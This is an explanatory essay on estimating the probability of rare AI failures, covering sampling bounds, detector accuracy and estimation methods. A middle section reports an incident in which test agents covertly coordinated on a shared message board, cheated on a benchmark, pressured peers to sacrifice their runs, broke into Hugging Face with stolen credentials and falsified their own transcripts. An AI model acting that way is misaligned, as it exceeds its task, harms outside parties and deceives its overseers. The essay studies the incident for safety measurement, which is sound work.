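# Measuring rare AI failures when severity is not a single scalar

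## What does it mean to measure a rare failure?

A rare failure of an AI system is an unwanted behaviour that occurs too seldom for a test of practical size to show it reliably. A language model might explain how to make a poison in one conversation out of a million. An agent, which is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser, might delete a customer's files in one job out of fifty thousand. Developers test for such behaviour before release, but Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A behaviour that never appears in testing can therefore occur daily after release.

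Most methods for estimating the probability of a rare failure need either a definition of the failure in advance or a score for how close each case came to it. For some failures, we have neither. A group of agents may coordinate in secret while each agent's record looks ordinary, and a harmless-looking text may carry a message that its human readers cannot see.

### The failure and its probability

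A failure has a probability only once three things are fixed. The *input distribution*, written D, is the source of the cases: which requests reach the model, and how often each one occurs. The model M turns an input x into an output M(x). The *failure indicator* C is a yes-or-no check on that output, equal to 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 if it does not. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, then define the quantity to estimate as

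$$p = \Pr_{x \sim D}[\,C(M(x)) = 1\,],$$

the chance that an input drawn from D makes the model fail. They call the task *low-probability estimation* when p is too small for ordinary sampling.

The value of p depends on the input distribution D as well as the model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that the observed rate also depends on how the evaluator provokes the model and scores its answers. A test that finds no failures on one distribution does not limit the failure rate on another, because the failures may all come from inputs that are very rare in the test but common in public use. Applying the result to the second distribution requires a further argument that links the two.

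Defining C requires human judgement. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) counts failures in three ways, each broader than the last: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus any other failure to refuse, and all of these plus gibberish. The expected number of incidents is the failure probability times the number of queries, so the same model outputs yield three different forecasts. For the gravest behaviours, no good C exists yet. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, assumes a "catastrophe detector" in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* but says it does not currently know how to build one with the properties it needs. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the same programme, treats defining the catastrophe as a separate problem that would remain even if the estimation problem were solved.

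### Why ordinary sampling fails

The obvious way to estimate p is to run the model n times and count the failures. Suppose the true probability is one in a million and the budget allows 10,000 independent runs. The chance of seeing even one failure is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.01.$$

Ninety-nine such tests in a hundred come back clean, and nearly all would still come back clean if the failure were a thousand times rarer. Wu and Hilton observe that a count that is almost always zero cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

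Kaur tabulates how often a model that does fail would still pass a test with no observed failures. The smallest test below has 520 prompts, the same number as AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The next has 2,100, the size of the largest of the eight test suites in Kaur's review.

| True failure rate | 520 runs | 2,100 runs | 10,000 runs | 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
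| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A clean test is still worth something, and the *rule of three* gives its worth. If the true probability is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Now look for the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

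For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If p were any larger, a test with no failures would have been less than 5% likely, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure probability.

Medicine has long used the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addressed it to surgeons who claimed zero deaths, or even zero complications, in their series of operations. For an AI model, 10,000 clean runs give an upper bound of 3 failures in 10,000, so a model used a million times a day could still fail up to 300 times a day. Lowering that bound to one failure a day would take three million clean runs.

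The bound is an upper limit rather than a best guess, and the true value may well be zero. In drug safety, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that using the rule to assign frequencies can make a side effect that nobody saw in the trials look more common than it is. The derivation also assumes that the runs are independent and that the indicator catches every failure, and real tests can violate both assumptions.

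### How bad, and how close

Some methods replace the yes-or-no check with a "score", a term used for two different numbers. A *severity score* ranks outcomes by how bad they are. A *guiding score* measures how close a case is to the failure, so that a search or sampling method can concentrate on the closest cases. For a walker on a cliff path, the height of the drop is a severity score, and the distance to the edge is a guiding score that doesn't depend on the height.

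Wu and Hilton's experiments show that a guiding score can work without measuring severity. They asked how often small language models would each output one particular token (a word or piece of a word). Hilton's example is "tree", a harmless word. The model assigns every token a number, called its logit, and in these experiments it outputs the token with the highest logit. The logit of "tree" on a given input therefore measures how close that input comes to producing the word.

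One family of estimators approaches a rare event in stages. Parulekar and Liu (2026) give the general form in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, where the evaluator chooses a score s and a threshold τ and defines the rare event as s ≥ τ. Cérou, Martel and Rousset (2022), who study such estimators for random physical processes in *Fluctuations of Rare Event Simulation with Monte Carlo Splitting*, describe the choice of s as the main bottleneck on efficiency and say that practitioners usually make it by intuition. The ideal score is known in theory, but it is built from the probability of reaching the event from the process's current state, and anyone who could compute that probability would already have the answer.

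### One scale, several scales, or a pattern across outputs

River floods are easy to measure because a single number, the water level at a gauge, both ranks them by severity and shows how near the river is to the top of the wall. Some AI failures are similar. If an agent makes unauthorised payments, for example, the total amount ranks the outcomes fairly well.

Other harms have several dimensions. Say a factory has two accidents in a year: one breaks a worker's leg, and the other spills solvent into a stream. Ranking them requires deciding how to weigh pollution against injury. AI transcripts raise the same problem. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has an auditing tool called Petri. It uses a second model, the judge, to rate each transcript on separate scales from 0 to 1. In Anthropic's illustration, transcript A scores far above transcript C on sycophancy (telling users what they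 want to hear) but below it on deception, so the scores alone don't determine which is worse. Mathematicians call a ranking that leaves some pairs unordered a *partial order*.

A *structural failure* is a fault in how the parts relate to each other, and no single output has to be extreme. A rigged auction is one example. In *Swimming in Dark Water*, Imhof, Madies and Huber (2026) reconstruct a cartel of road builders that ran in the Swiss canton of Ticino from 1999 to 2005. The firms met every week and agreed who would win each available contract. The others then submitted "cover bids", which had to be high enough to lose and, under the cartel's written rules, formally justifiable from the official tender documents. An official who read one of these bids on its own would have found a properly costed offer. The fraud was in the coordination between the bids, which raised prices by an estimated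 45% or more.

The cartel rigged virtually every contract, so the example illustrates structure, not rarity. The harm did have a size, the overcharge, but that figure describes the whole arrangement, and nobody could have worked it out from a single bid. The bids were too high, but the canton's engineers had come to base their own cost estimates on cartel prices, so even this was hard to detect until the cartel collapsed and the lowest bids fell to roughly 30 percentage points below the estimates.

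### Marginal and joint distributions

The *marginal distribution* of a variable describes how it varies on its own, while the *joint distribution* of several variables describes how they vary together.

Suppose two night guards are each absent one night in ten. The building is unguarded one night in a hundred if their absences are independent, but one night in ten if they are always absent on the same nights. Each guard's attendance has the same marginal distribution in both cases, so you can tell the cases apart only by comparing the two records night by night.

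Honest bids for road contracts rise and fall together to some extent because all the firms pay for the same asphalt. One standard test for bid rigging, which *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (2020) describes, estimates how each firm's bids depend on its costs and then checks whether the unexplained remainders are correlated between firms. A correlation points to possible collusion but does not prove it, and the lack of one proves little. In Ticino, Imhof and colleagues found that tests of this type missed much of the collusion because the cartel had assigned contracts by workload and distance, much as real competition would have done.

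### What counts as one case

The *unit of analysis* is whatever a rate's denominator counts, which may be an output, a run (one execution of a model or agent on one task), a group of agents, or a whole deployment. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's published description of its Claude 2 model. Four of 328 test prompts (1.2%) drew a response that was judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the document does not give the number of harmful responses. Readers therefore cannot calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is the rate that matters to users.

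For structural failures, the choice of unit can change the conclusion. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 clean transcripts from agents that work in teams of ten. If each transcript counts as one trial, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate. But teams, not single agents, coordinate covertly, and there are only 1,000 teams. Even a perfect check of each team would give a bound of 0.3%, ten times higher.

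### How good is the detector?

Measuring failures requires a detector, a person or automated system that decides which cases are failures. Two rates describe its accuracy. *Sensitivity* is the share of real failures it flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases it flags. A detector that flags 18 of 20 real failures and 10 of 1,000 harmless cases has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

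When a failure is rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. *The First Positive* (2022) works through a medical test for a condition that one person in 250,000 has. If the test catches every case and gives a false alarm for only one in 13,000 healthy people, then among 13 million people it would find 52 true cases and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so just 4.9% of the positive results would be real.

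Many detectors output a score instead of a verdict, and researchers often summarise them by the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. If two failures score 0.9 and 0.4 and three harmless cases score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the failure scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. The AUROC doesn't account for how rare failures are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms for each failure it catches.

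*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a detector can fail by looking at the wrong unit. In its simulated auctions, the colluding bidders' offers moved together, but each bidder's own offers had exactly the same distribution as under honest competition. Any test that reads only one bidder's history must therefore flag collusion and honesty equally often, and more data of the same kind cannot help. Statistics computed from one bidder's record reached an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.55, which is close to guessing, even with 10,000 rounds of data. Tests that compared pairs of bidders in the same data could detect the collusion every time once the link between the bidders was strong enough.

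The meaning of a clean result therefore depends on how failures were looked for. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who assess medical trials, recommends checking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a trial reports zero events. A developer who reads 10,000 transcripts one at a time and objects to none has bounded the rate of individually objectionable transcripts, but still doesn't know how often the agents acted in concert. Reading more transcripts in the same way wouldn't help. This raises the question of which parts of the measuring tools depend on severity being a single number, and what follows for failures where it isn't.

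## What does a failure of structure look like in practice?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given each agent its own task and its own isolated computer, and had told none of them to attack anyone. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week and worked together to cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack. The test scored each agent on its own task, so the scores did not show the cooperation.

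The fullest public account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), outside researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had to decide what to count and then work out how much of it they had found.

### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must break into a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back a secret string, the "flag", as proof. Its makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken that way, which they had not intended. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, there were 198 tasks (22%) that none of its models had ever solved. The 22% figure is probably lower because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so an agent could pass an "impossible"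 task by another route.

Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Their computers shared an internal store of software packages, and on the evening of July 8 an agent discovered it could leave text there for others to read and posted a request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting, and they had found a way to work out the flag for any task.

Submitting that flag would have earned full marks. But agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected a second check on *how* they had obtained the flag. Most of what they did next was an attempt to fool that check, which OpenAI had never enabled. This led agents to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to find details of the scorer.

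Impossible tasks drove much of the behaviour. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from the 198 unsolved ones. That makes an unsolved task about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47.$$

Participation also rose with the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed each agent. A test with solvable tasks and small reasoning budgets might have produced no board, an extreme case of the dependence on the input distribution described in the previous section.

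### How the agents divided the work

The agent that started the board passed its notes to a second agent, which had the same task and a much larger budget. While active, this second agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues took 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to it. (With a sample that small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%.)

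Some agents looked for weaknesses, others for login details, and others coordinated. They developed conventions such as HOLD, a request to pause, and VETO, which blocked a plan. These conventions worked unevenly. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none arrived. Others overwrote each other's work, and a few refused to take part.

Some experiments needed an agent that would risk wrecking its own run. "Recruiter" agents looked for volunteers with little budget left and pressured agents that expected to fail because they had already seen their flag by cheating. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated, then wrote: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another announced a dangerous experiment and never posted again, and its transcript ends soon afterwards. A score sheet would list such a run as an ordinary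 failed task, although messages from other agents on the board explain why it failed.

Unlike in the Ticino cartel, the individual records in this incident looked suspicious. Agents wrote about the board openly in their reasoning ("We've found other agents!"), and many acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. Anyone who opened one of these transcripts would probably have seen that something was wrong, which made the incident easy to detect for a structural failure. But a reader could not have learned from a single transcript how many agents were involved, who was directing them, or why some had ended their own runs.

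### One failure, 700 or 1,200?

The answer depends on the unit of analysis. The only published count of agents launched is "tens of thousands", so the first two rates below are wide ranges.

| What counts as one case | What counts as failure | Failures | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent in the test | Using the board | about 1,200 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 1.2% to 12% |
| An agent in the test | Joining the attack | about 700 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.7% to 7% |
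| An agent on the board | Joining the attack | about 700 | about 1,200 | about 58% |
| An agent on the board for at least four hours before the attack | Joining the attack | over 480 | 533 | over 90% |
| The whole set of test runs | An attack by a group of agents | 1 | 1 | 100% |

A developer deciding whether to run another test of this kind needs the last row, which has only one case. If such an attack has probability p per test, the chance of seeing one in a single test is p. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, one attack in one test therefore rules out only values of p below 5%, at 95% confidence. Even that conclusion is too strong, since the investigators studied this test because it had gone wrong.

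The per-agent rates have larger samples, but they don't carry over to other tests. Suppose the true rate of board use was 6%. Multiplying would predict 0.6 board users in a test with ten agents, but ten agents might never have found each other. An agent tested alone has nobody to write to, so its measured rate of joining a group is zero, whatever it would do among other agents. Anderson makes a related point in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that a test of one agent might bring out the same bad behaviour but cannot show how a group would develop. The 700 decisions to join were also not independent, so an error bound that treats them as 700 separate trials would be far too narrow.

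It is also unclear whether the board changed the agents' behavior or merely attracted agents that were already cheating. Anderson thinks agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat, which would make the high rates in the third and fourth rows partly a result of selection. But some agents justified the attack in their reasoning by noting that their peers were doing it. Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them demonstrated a way in, but a working method would attract agents even without peer influence.

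The obvious experiment would be to run the same model on the same tasks with and without a board. Wijk and colleagues could not do this because about 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident.

### Rebuilding the record

The investigators started with the board. OpenAI had saved a copy of the relevant part of the package store, which held about 20 million files and directories. The agents had begun their messages with the same two letters, probably so that the messages would appear at the top of a listing, and about 1.2 million entries had this prefix. An OpenAI researcher helped the team examine the rest, which did not look like deliberate communication.

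Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of large files, which agents had cut into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post. After reassembly, there were about 6,000 files, 63,000 other messages, and a few thousand items that the team could not classify. Counting each entry as a message would have overstated the traffic about seventeenfold.

Next the team needed the transcripts of the agents that wrote the messages. OpenAI first supplied about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how complete this set was, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the writer of each. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the team could find the writers of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 attack messages and traced 25% of them. OpenAI estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity, after allowing for writers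 that the search had missed.

For the final visit OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied the transcript of every agent in the test whose record mentioned the board's address and prefix. This brought the total to about 1,300. The team drew another 100 messages:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the writer and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the probable writer but not the action | 6 |
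| Found no writer | 1 |

With one miss in 100 sampled messages, the 95% upper limit on the missing share is about 4.7%, which fits the paper's statement that these agents produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity. But because the check samples messages rather than agents, it is very likely to include an agent that posted thousands of times and cannot include one that only read the board.

Besides improving the totals, the larger set led the investigators to discover that agents had succeeded in altering parts of their own transcripts. An earlier search for deception in the smaller set had missed this.

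The team also had to reconstruct timing, because the transcripts gave no times for individual actions. They estimated these times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In about 139,000 checks against known times, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but a few were hours out. Such errors matter when judging whether one agent influenced another. For example, agents set up personal mailboxes on the board, and the team believes two of them had the idea separately, a conclusion that depends partly on the order of events.

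### How far to trust the reconstruction

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. The falsifications the team found were small, obvious tests. However, 7% is a minimum, because the AI search missed several cases the authors knew about from other work, and a fully successful alteration might leave no trace. Most transcripts were also missing some activity. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board. Agents also communicated elsewhere, including through outside services. The authors believe this was a small minority of the traffic, though they did not check OpenAI's estimate carefully.

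The most serious limitation is that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, did most of the analysis. The team gave the work to copies of the model because it had six days on site and the transcripts often ran to millions of tokens. The analysis used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident.

These AI analysts made errors that the team did not catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The team saw no sign that the analysts had lied,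 but is not confident that it would have noticed.

This kind of counting is hard when the behaviour is rare. In one search, the team used a classifier to look through all the transcripts for agents that considered warning a human. It flagged 10, of which between 3 and 6 were real, and none of those agents went on to give a warning. Nobody knows how many real cases the classifier missed.

Outside critics objected to the choice of analyst and the terms of the investigation. OpenAI set the dates, agreed a list of seven questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public information from the text. The investigators could not ask whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, the most important question for anyone estimating a rate across tests. Anderson argues more generally that a monitor should be a different model from the one it watches, ideally from a different family, because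 copies of a model may fail in the same way at the same time. OpenAI's own account provides little of the missing information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that it contains almost none of the models' reasoning in their own words, and none from OpenAI's staff.

These objections weaken some of the findings more than others. The figure of 1,200 agents rests mainly on a text search that another team could repeat. The figure of 700 comes from an AI classifier's judgement of who took part in the attack, and the account of the agents' motives depends almost entirely on AI analysts. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is the least secure, since a biased or dishonest analyst would have produced the same result.

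### When OpenAI noticed the boards

Some OpenAI staff had known about message boards for weeks. Agents posted the first known message on May 12, during training. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using a board and instances of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the package store as an improvised message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

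On July 4 the agents' heavy traffic knocked the store offline. Responders found that someone had gained administrator access. They rebuilt the store and restarted the tests on July 7. The rebuild erased the old board, but agents had a new one running the next day. OpenAI writes that the leaders in charge of the response did not realize the board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered.

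Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI's next alert, on July 19, was for unusual activity in its own systems. Its staff linked the agents to the break-in on July 20, 55 days after the first sighting and a week after the attack had ended. The responders had treated the earlier signs as software security faults, and their repairs did not stop the agents from finding each other again.

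OpenAI had automated monitors that read models' reasoning, but was not running them on these tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) claims that the company's current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote. However, OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at catching this type of behaviour, so their success on the same transcripts is weak evidence of how they would handle a group of agents that wrote less openly.

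## How is the probability of a defined rare failure estimated?

Repeating OpenAI's test thousands of times to see how often it ends in an attack would be far too expensive. Three families of methods can estimate a small probability from fewer runs than ordinary sampling needs. *Importance sampling* makes the failure artificially common, then corrects the estimate to account for this. *Activation extrapolation* uses the values inside a model on ordinary inputs to project how often they would reach the point of failure. *Multilevel splitting* divides the path to the failure into stages.

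All three methods start from the input distribution D, the model M and the failure indicator C. Each also uses a number, and how it uses that number determines whether it works only for failures that someone can rank by severity.

Wu and Hilton brought the problem to language models in 2024 by estimating the probability that a model outputs a particular token on random inputs. They used models with one, two or four layers and eight kinds of input, including hexadecimal strings, Spanish words and fragments of Python code. For each model and kind of input, they picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They knew these probabilities approximately from running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs. Each estimation method was then limited to roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) calls to the model, too few for ordinary sampling to produce a typical target even once.

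### Importance sampling

Let D(x) be the chance of drawing the input x from the real distribution. The evaluator chooses a second distribution, Q, in which failures are more common. If C(x) is the verdict on the model's output for x, the failure probability is

$$p=\sum_x D(x)\,C(x)=\sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}\,C(x).$$

The second step multiplies and divides by Q(x), which leaves the value unchanged but makes the right-hand side an average over inputs drawn from Q. The evaluator can therefore sample from Q and count each failure as D(x)/Q(x), its *weight*, instead of as 1. For example, a failure that is a thousand times more likely under Q than under D has a weight of 1/1000.

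Suppose every input has five words, each word has a one-in-ten chance of being "red", and the model fails only when all five are "red". The true probability is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, so 1,000 ordinary inputs have about a 1% chance of containing a failure. Now let Q make each word "red" half the time. One input in 32 then causes a failure, and 1,000 draws give about 31 of them. Each has a weight of (0.1/0.5)⁵ = 0.00032, so the estimate is

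$$\frac{31 \times 0.00032}{1{,}000} \approx 0.0000099,$$

very close to the true value. Its typical error is about 18%, and ordinary sampling would need some 3.2 million inputs to do as well.

With a real model, nobody knows in advance which tokens to favour when sampling inputs. Wu and Hilton used the target token's logit to choose them. One of their methods measures how much each possible token in each position tends to raise that logit, and makes the tokens that raise it more common in the sampled inputs. It treats the positions separately, so it can miss behaviour that occurs only when the last two tokens match. Their other method takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that raise the logit.

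As a guiding score, the logit helps to choose Q. It plays no part in deciding what counts as a failure.

### Rare answers to a single question

Wu and Hilton's models always output the highest-scoring token, so only the inputs were random. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question may get 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a harmful answer to one fixed question.

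Researchers first put 313 harmful questions to five openly available models, 10,000 times each. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each question once, always choosing its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. Over 10,000 randomised attempts per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

To avoid so many attempts, Angell and colleagues sample from a less safe copy of the model. They make it by *activation steering*, which changes the model's internal values as it runs, in this case by weakening a pattern associated with refusing. The weights correct for the difference between the copy and the original. Strong steering often produces harmful answers, but in words the original would seldom use, which makes the weights vary widely. So they also blend the copy with the original, or switch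 to the original after the first few tokens, and search for the settings that give the steadiest estimates.

With 1,000 samples from the copy, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 samples of the original. Overall, Angell and colleagues report that they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and about 500 were enough for probabilities near 1 in 10,000. However, this comparison leaves out every question for which 10,000 ordinary attempts gave no harmful answer. It therefore provides little evidence about much smaller probabilities, such as the 5 in a trillion that they report for one question to the model Phi-4. A reworded version of that question had an estimated probability of 1.5 in 1,000, so an accurate figure for one wording may not hold for another. (Forecasting from tested questions to new ones is a separate problem.)

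A judge model rates the severity of each answer as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and Angell and colleagues count any answer rated 0.75 or higher as harmful. The method uses the score only for this cutoff, so an answer rated 0.75 counts the same as one rated 1.

In a second experiment, on sycophancy and invented facts, the judge gave each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for the unwanted trait and one for coherence. An answer counted as a failure if both scores were at least 50. A yes-or-no indicator like this can combine two scales without anyone having to decide how many points on one equal a point on the other.

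### Activation extrapolation

Suppose the target token's logit is on average 10 below the highest other logit, and this gap has a standard deviation of 2. The model outputs the target when the gap falls to zero, which is five standard deviations below its average. If the gap is normally distributed, this happens with probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, which the evaluator can calculate without seeing it happen.

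The estimate is very sensitive to the fitted curve. If the true standard deviation is 2.2, the probability is 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, so a 10% error in the standard deviation makes the estimate nearly ten times too low. Wu and Hilton's simplest extrapolation method works roughly this way, and it did little better than guessing the same constant for every token.

The better method splits the model's final internal values into two parts that together determine the output. It pairs the first part from every sampled input with the second part from every other, which turns 65,536 inputs into about 4.3 billion artificial cases. The estimate is the share of these cases that would produce the target. Recombination helps most when both parts contribute about equally to the failure, and adds nothing when only one part matters.

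The method also assumes that the two parts are independent. Wu and Hilton choose them to be uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition because two uncorrelated values can still both be extreme on the same unusual inputs. When they gave the method many more samples, its accuracy levelled off below that of importance sampling, which points to the independence assumption as the cause.

They compared the methods with a penalty called the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, it is

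$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1.$$

A perfect estimate costs 0. One that is ten times too high costs 1.4, and one that is ten times too low costs 6.7. These are the averages over the eight kinds of input:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation with a bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Extrapolation by recombination | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
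| Importance sampling, positions treated separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best at every model size, and the random walk was best on the largest model. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. But even the best score, 1.48, is about what an evaluator would get by overestimating every probability tenfold.

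Of the two extrapolation methods, the bell-curve version needs the number because it extrapolates the gap between the logits. Recombination needs only a rule for which internal values produce the failure and the assumption of independence.

### Multilevel splitting

For this method, the evaluator needs a guiding score s that reaches a threshold τ when the failure occurs. The evaluator places a series of lower levels on the way, L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = τ. Since a case can reach a level only by passing all the lower ones, the failure probability is a product:

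$$p=\Pr(s\ge L_1)\times\prod_{k=2}^{K}\Pr(s\ge L_k \mid s\ge L_{k-1}).$$

With six levels, each of which a tenth of the remaining cases reach, the product is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

The evaluator might start with 1,000 random cases, keep the 100 with the highest scores, and copy those until there are 1,000 again. To spread the copies out, the evaluator then makes small random changes to each one, rejecting any that take its score below the current cutoff. Repeating these steps moves the whole group towards the failure, so the evaluator doesn't have to wait for a one-in-a-million event to occur by chance.

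Structural engineers have used a close variant, *subset simulation*, for over two decades. According to *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), estimating a probability of 1 in 100,000 to within 10% takes about 10 million runs with ordinary sampling and about 100,000 with subset simulation.

Parulekar and Liu tried splitting on Wu and Hilton's test. Text is hard to change slightly because it changes by whole tokens, so they changed the model's final internal values instead. Their guiding score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens, and the failure begins when this score reaches zero. Changing the internal values requires a statistical model of which values are plausible. Where extreme values were more common in reality than in the fitted model, some of their estimates were far too low. The procedure can also reach internal values that no text would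 produce.

Wu and Hilton's earlier ranking used the Itakura–Saito loss, which is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted every method's output with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. An evaluator measuring a real rare failure doesn't have those probabilities. Parulekar and Liu therefore designed a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the evaluator choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

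When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting beat every other method on the one- and four-layer models and tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, recombination beat splitting because it tends to overestimate. The importance sampling methods often found no failures for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. A developer screening for a catastrophe might reasonably prefer recombination, while one with a limited budget for investigating alarms might not.

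The true values are also uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of one in a billion should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, and Parulekar and Liu put the resulting standard error at 48%.

### Learning the guiding score

Logits are a convenient score for a single token, but scoring how close an ordinary conversation is to a jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to break its safety rules, is much harder. Wang and colleagues learn the score from examples, using a method called SCARCE. It represents each case as a list of numbers taken from a neural network and measures how close the case is to known failures, a measure they call a "ruler".

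One experiment estimated how often small random changes to images of handwritten digits would make a classifier misread them. Testing a million changes per image put the true average at 4.03 in 1,000. The best learned scores gave averages of 4.02 to 4.03 in 1,000, while conventional subset simulation gave 9.6. The learned scores were clearly better, but a failure that happens four times in 1,000 is not especially rare.

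The jailbreak experiment is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues report an average error of 2.6%, but the attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, which ordinary sampling can measure easily. They made the event rare by multiplying that rate by an assumed share of attackers among users, such as one in a thousand. The estimates agree well with the reference values, but those values had an uncertainty of about 28%, so the estimates may differ from the true rates by more than 2.6%.

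The ruler flags some harmless conversations and misses some jailbreaks, so a correction is necessary:

$$\Pr(\text{failure})=\Pr(\text{flag})\times\frac{\text{share of flags that are real}}{\text{sensitivity}}.$$

If the ruler flags 1% of conversations, 60% of those flags are real and it catches 75% of real failures, the failure rate is 0.8% (1% × 0.60 / 0.75). The 60% and the 75% both have to be estimated from labelled examples. When Wang and colleagues switched to another style of attack, the old correction gave an error of about 42%, and refitting it on examples of the new attack reduced the error to 2.9%. With SCARCE, the evaluator doesn't have to design a score by hand, but the method still reduces each case to one number and needs known failures of the right kind.

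### Do the methods need a severity scale?

In principle, importance sampling and splitting don't require a scalar measure of severity. Importance sampling uses two distributions and a yes-or-no indicator of failure, and splitting adds a guiding score that need not measure harm. A "case" can be anything the evaluator can generate repeatedly, including the combined records of a team of agents. If an indicator can recognise covert coordination in those records, these methods can estimate the probability of that coordination.

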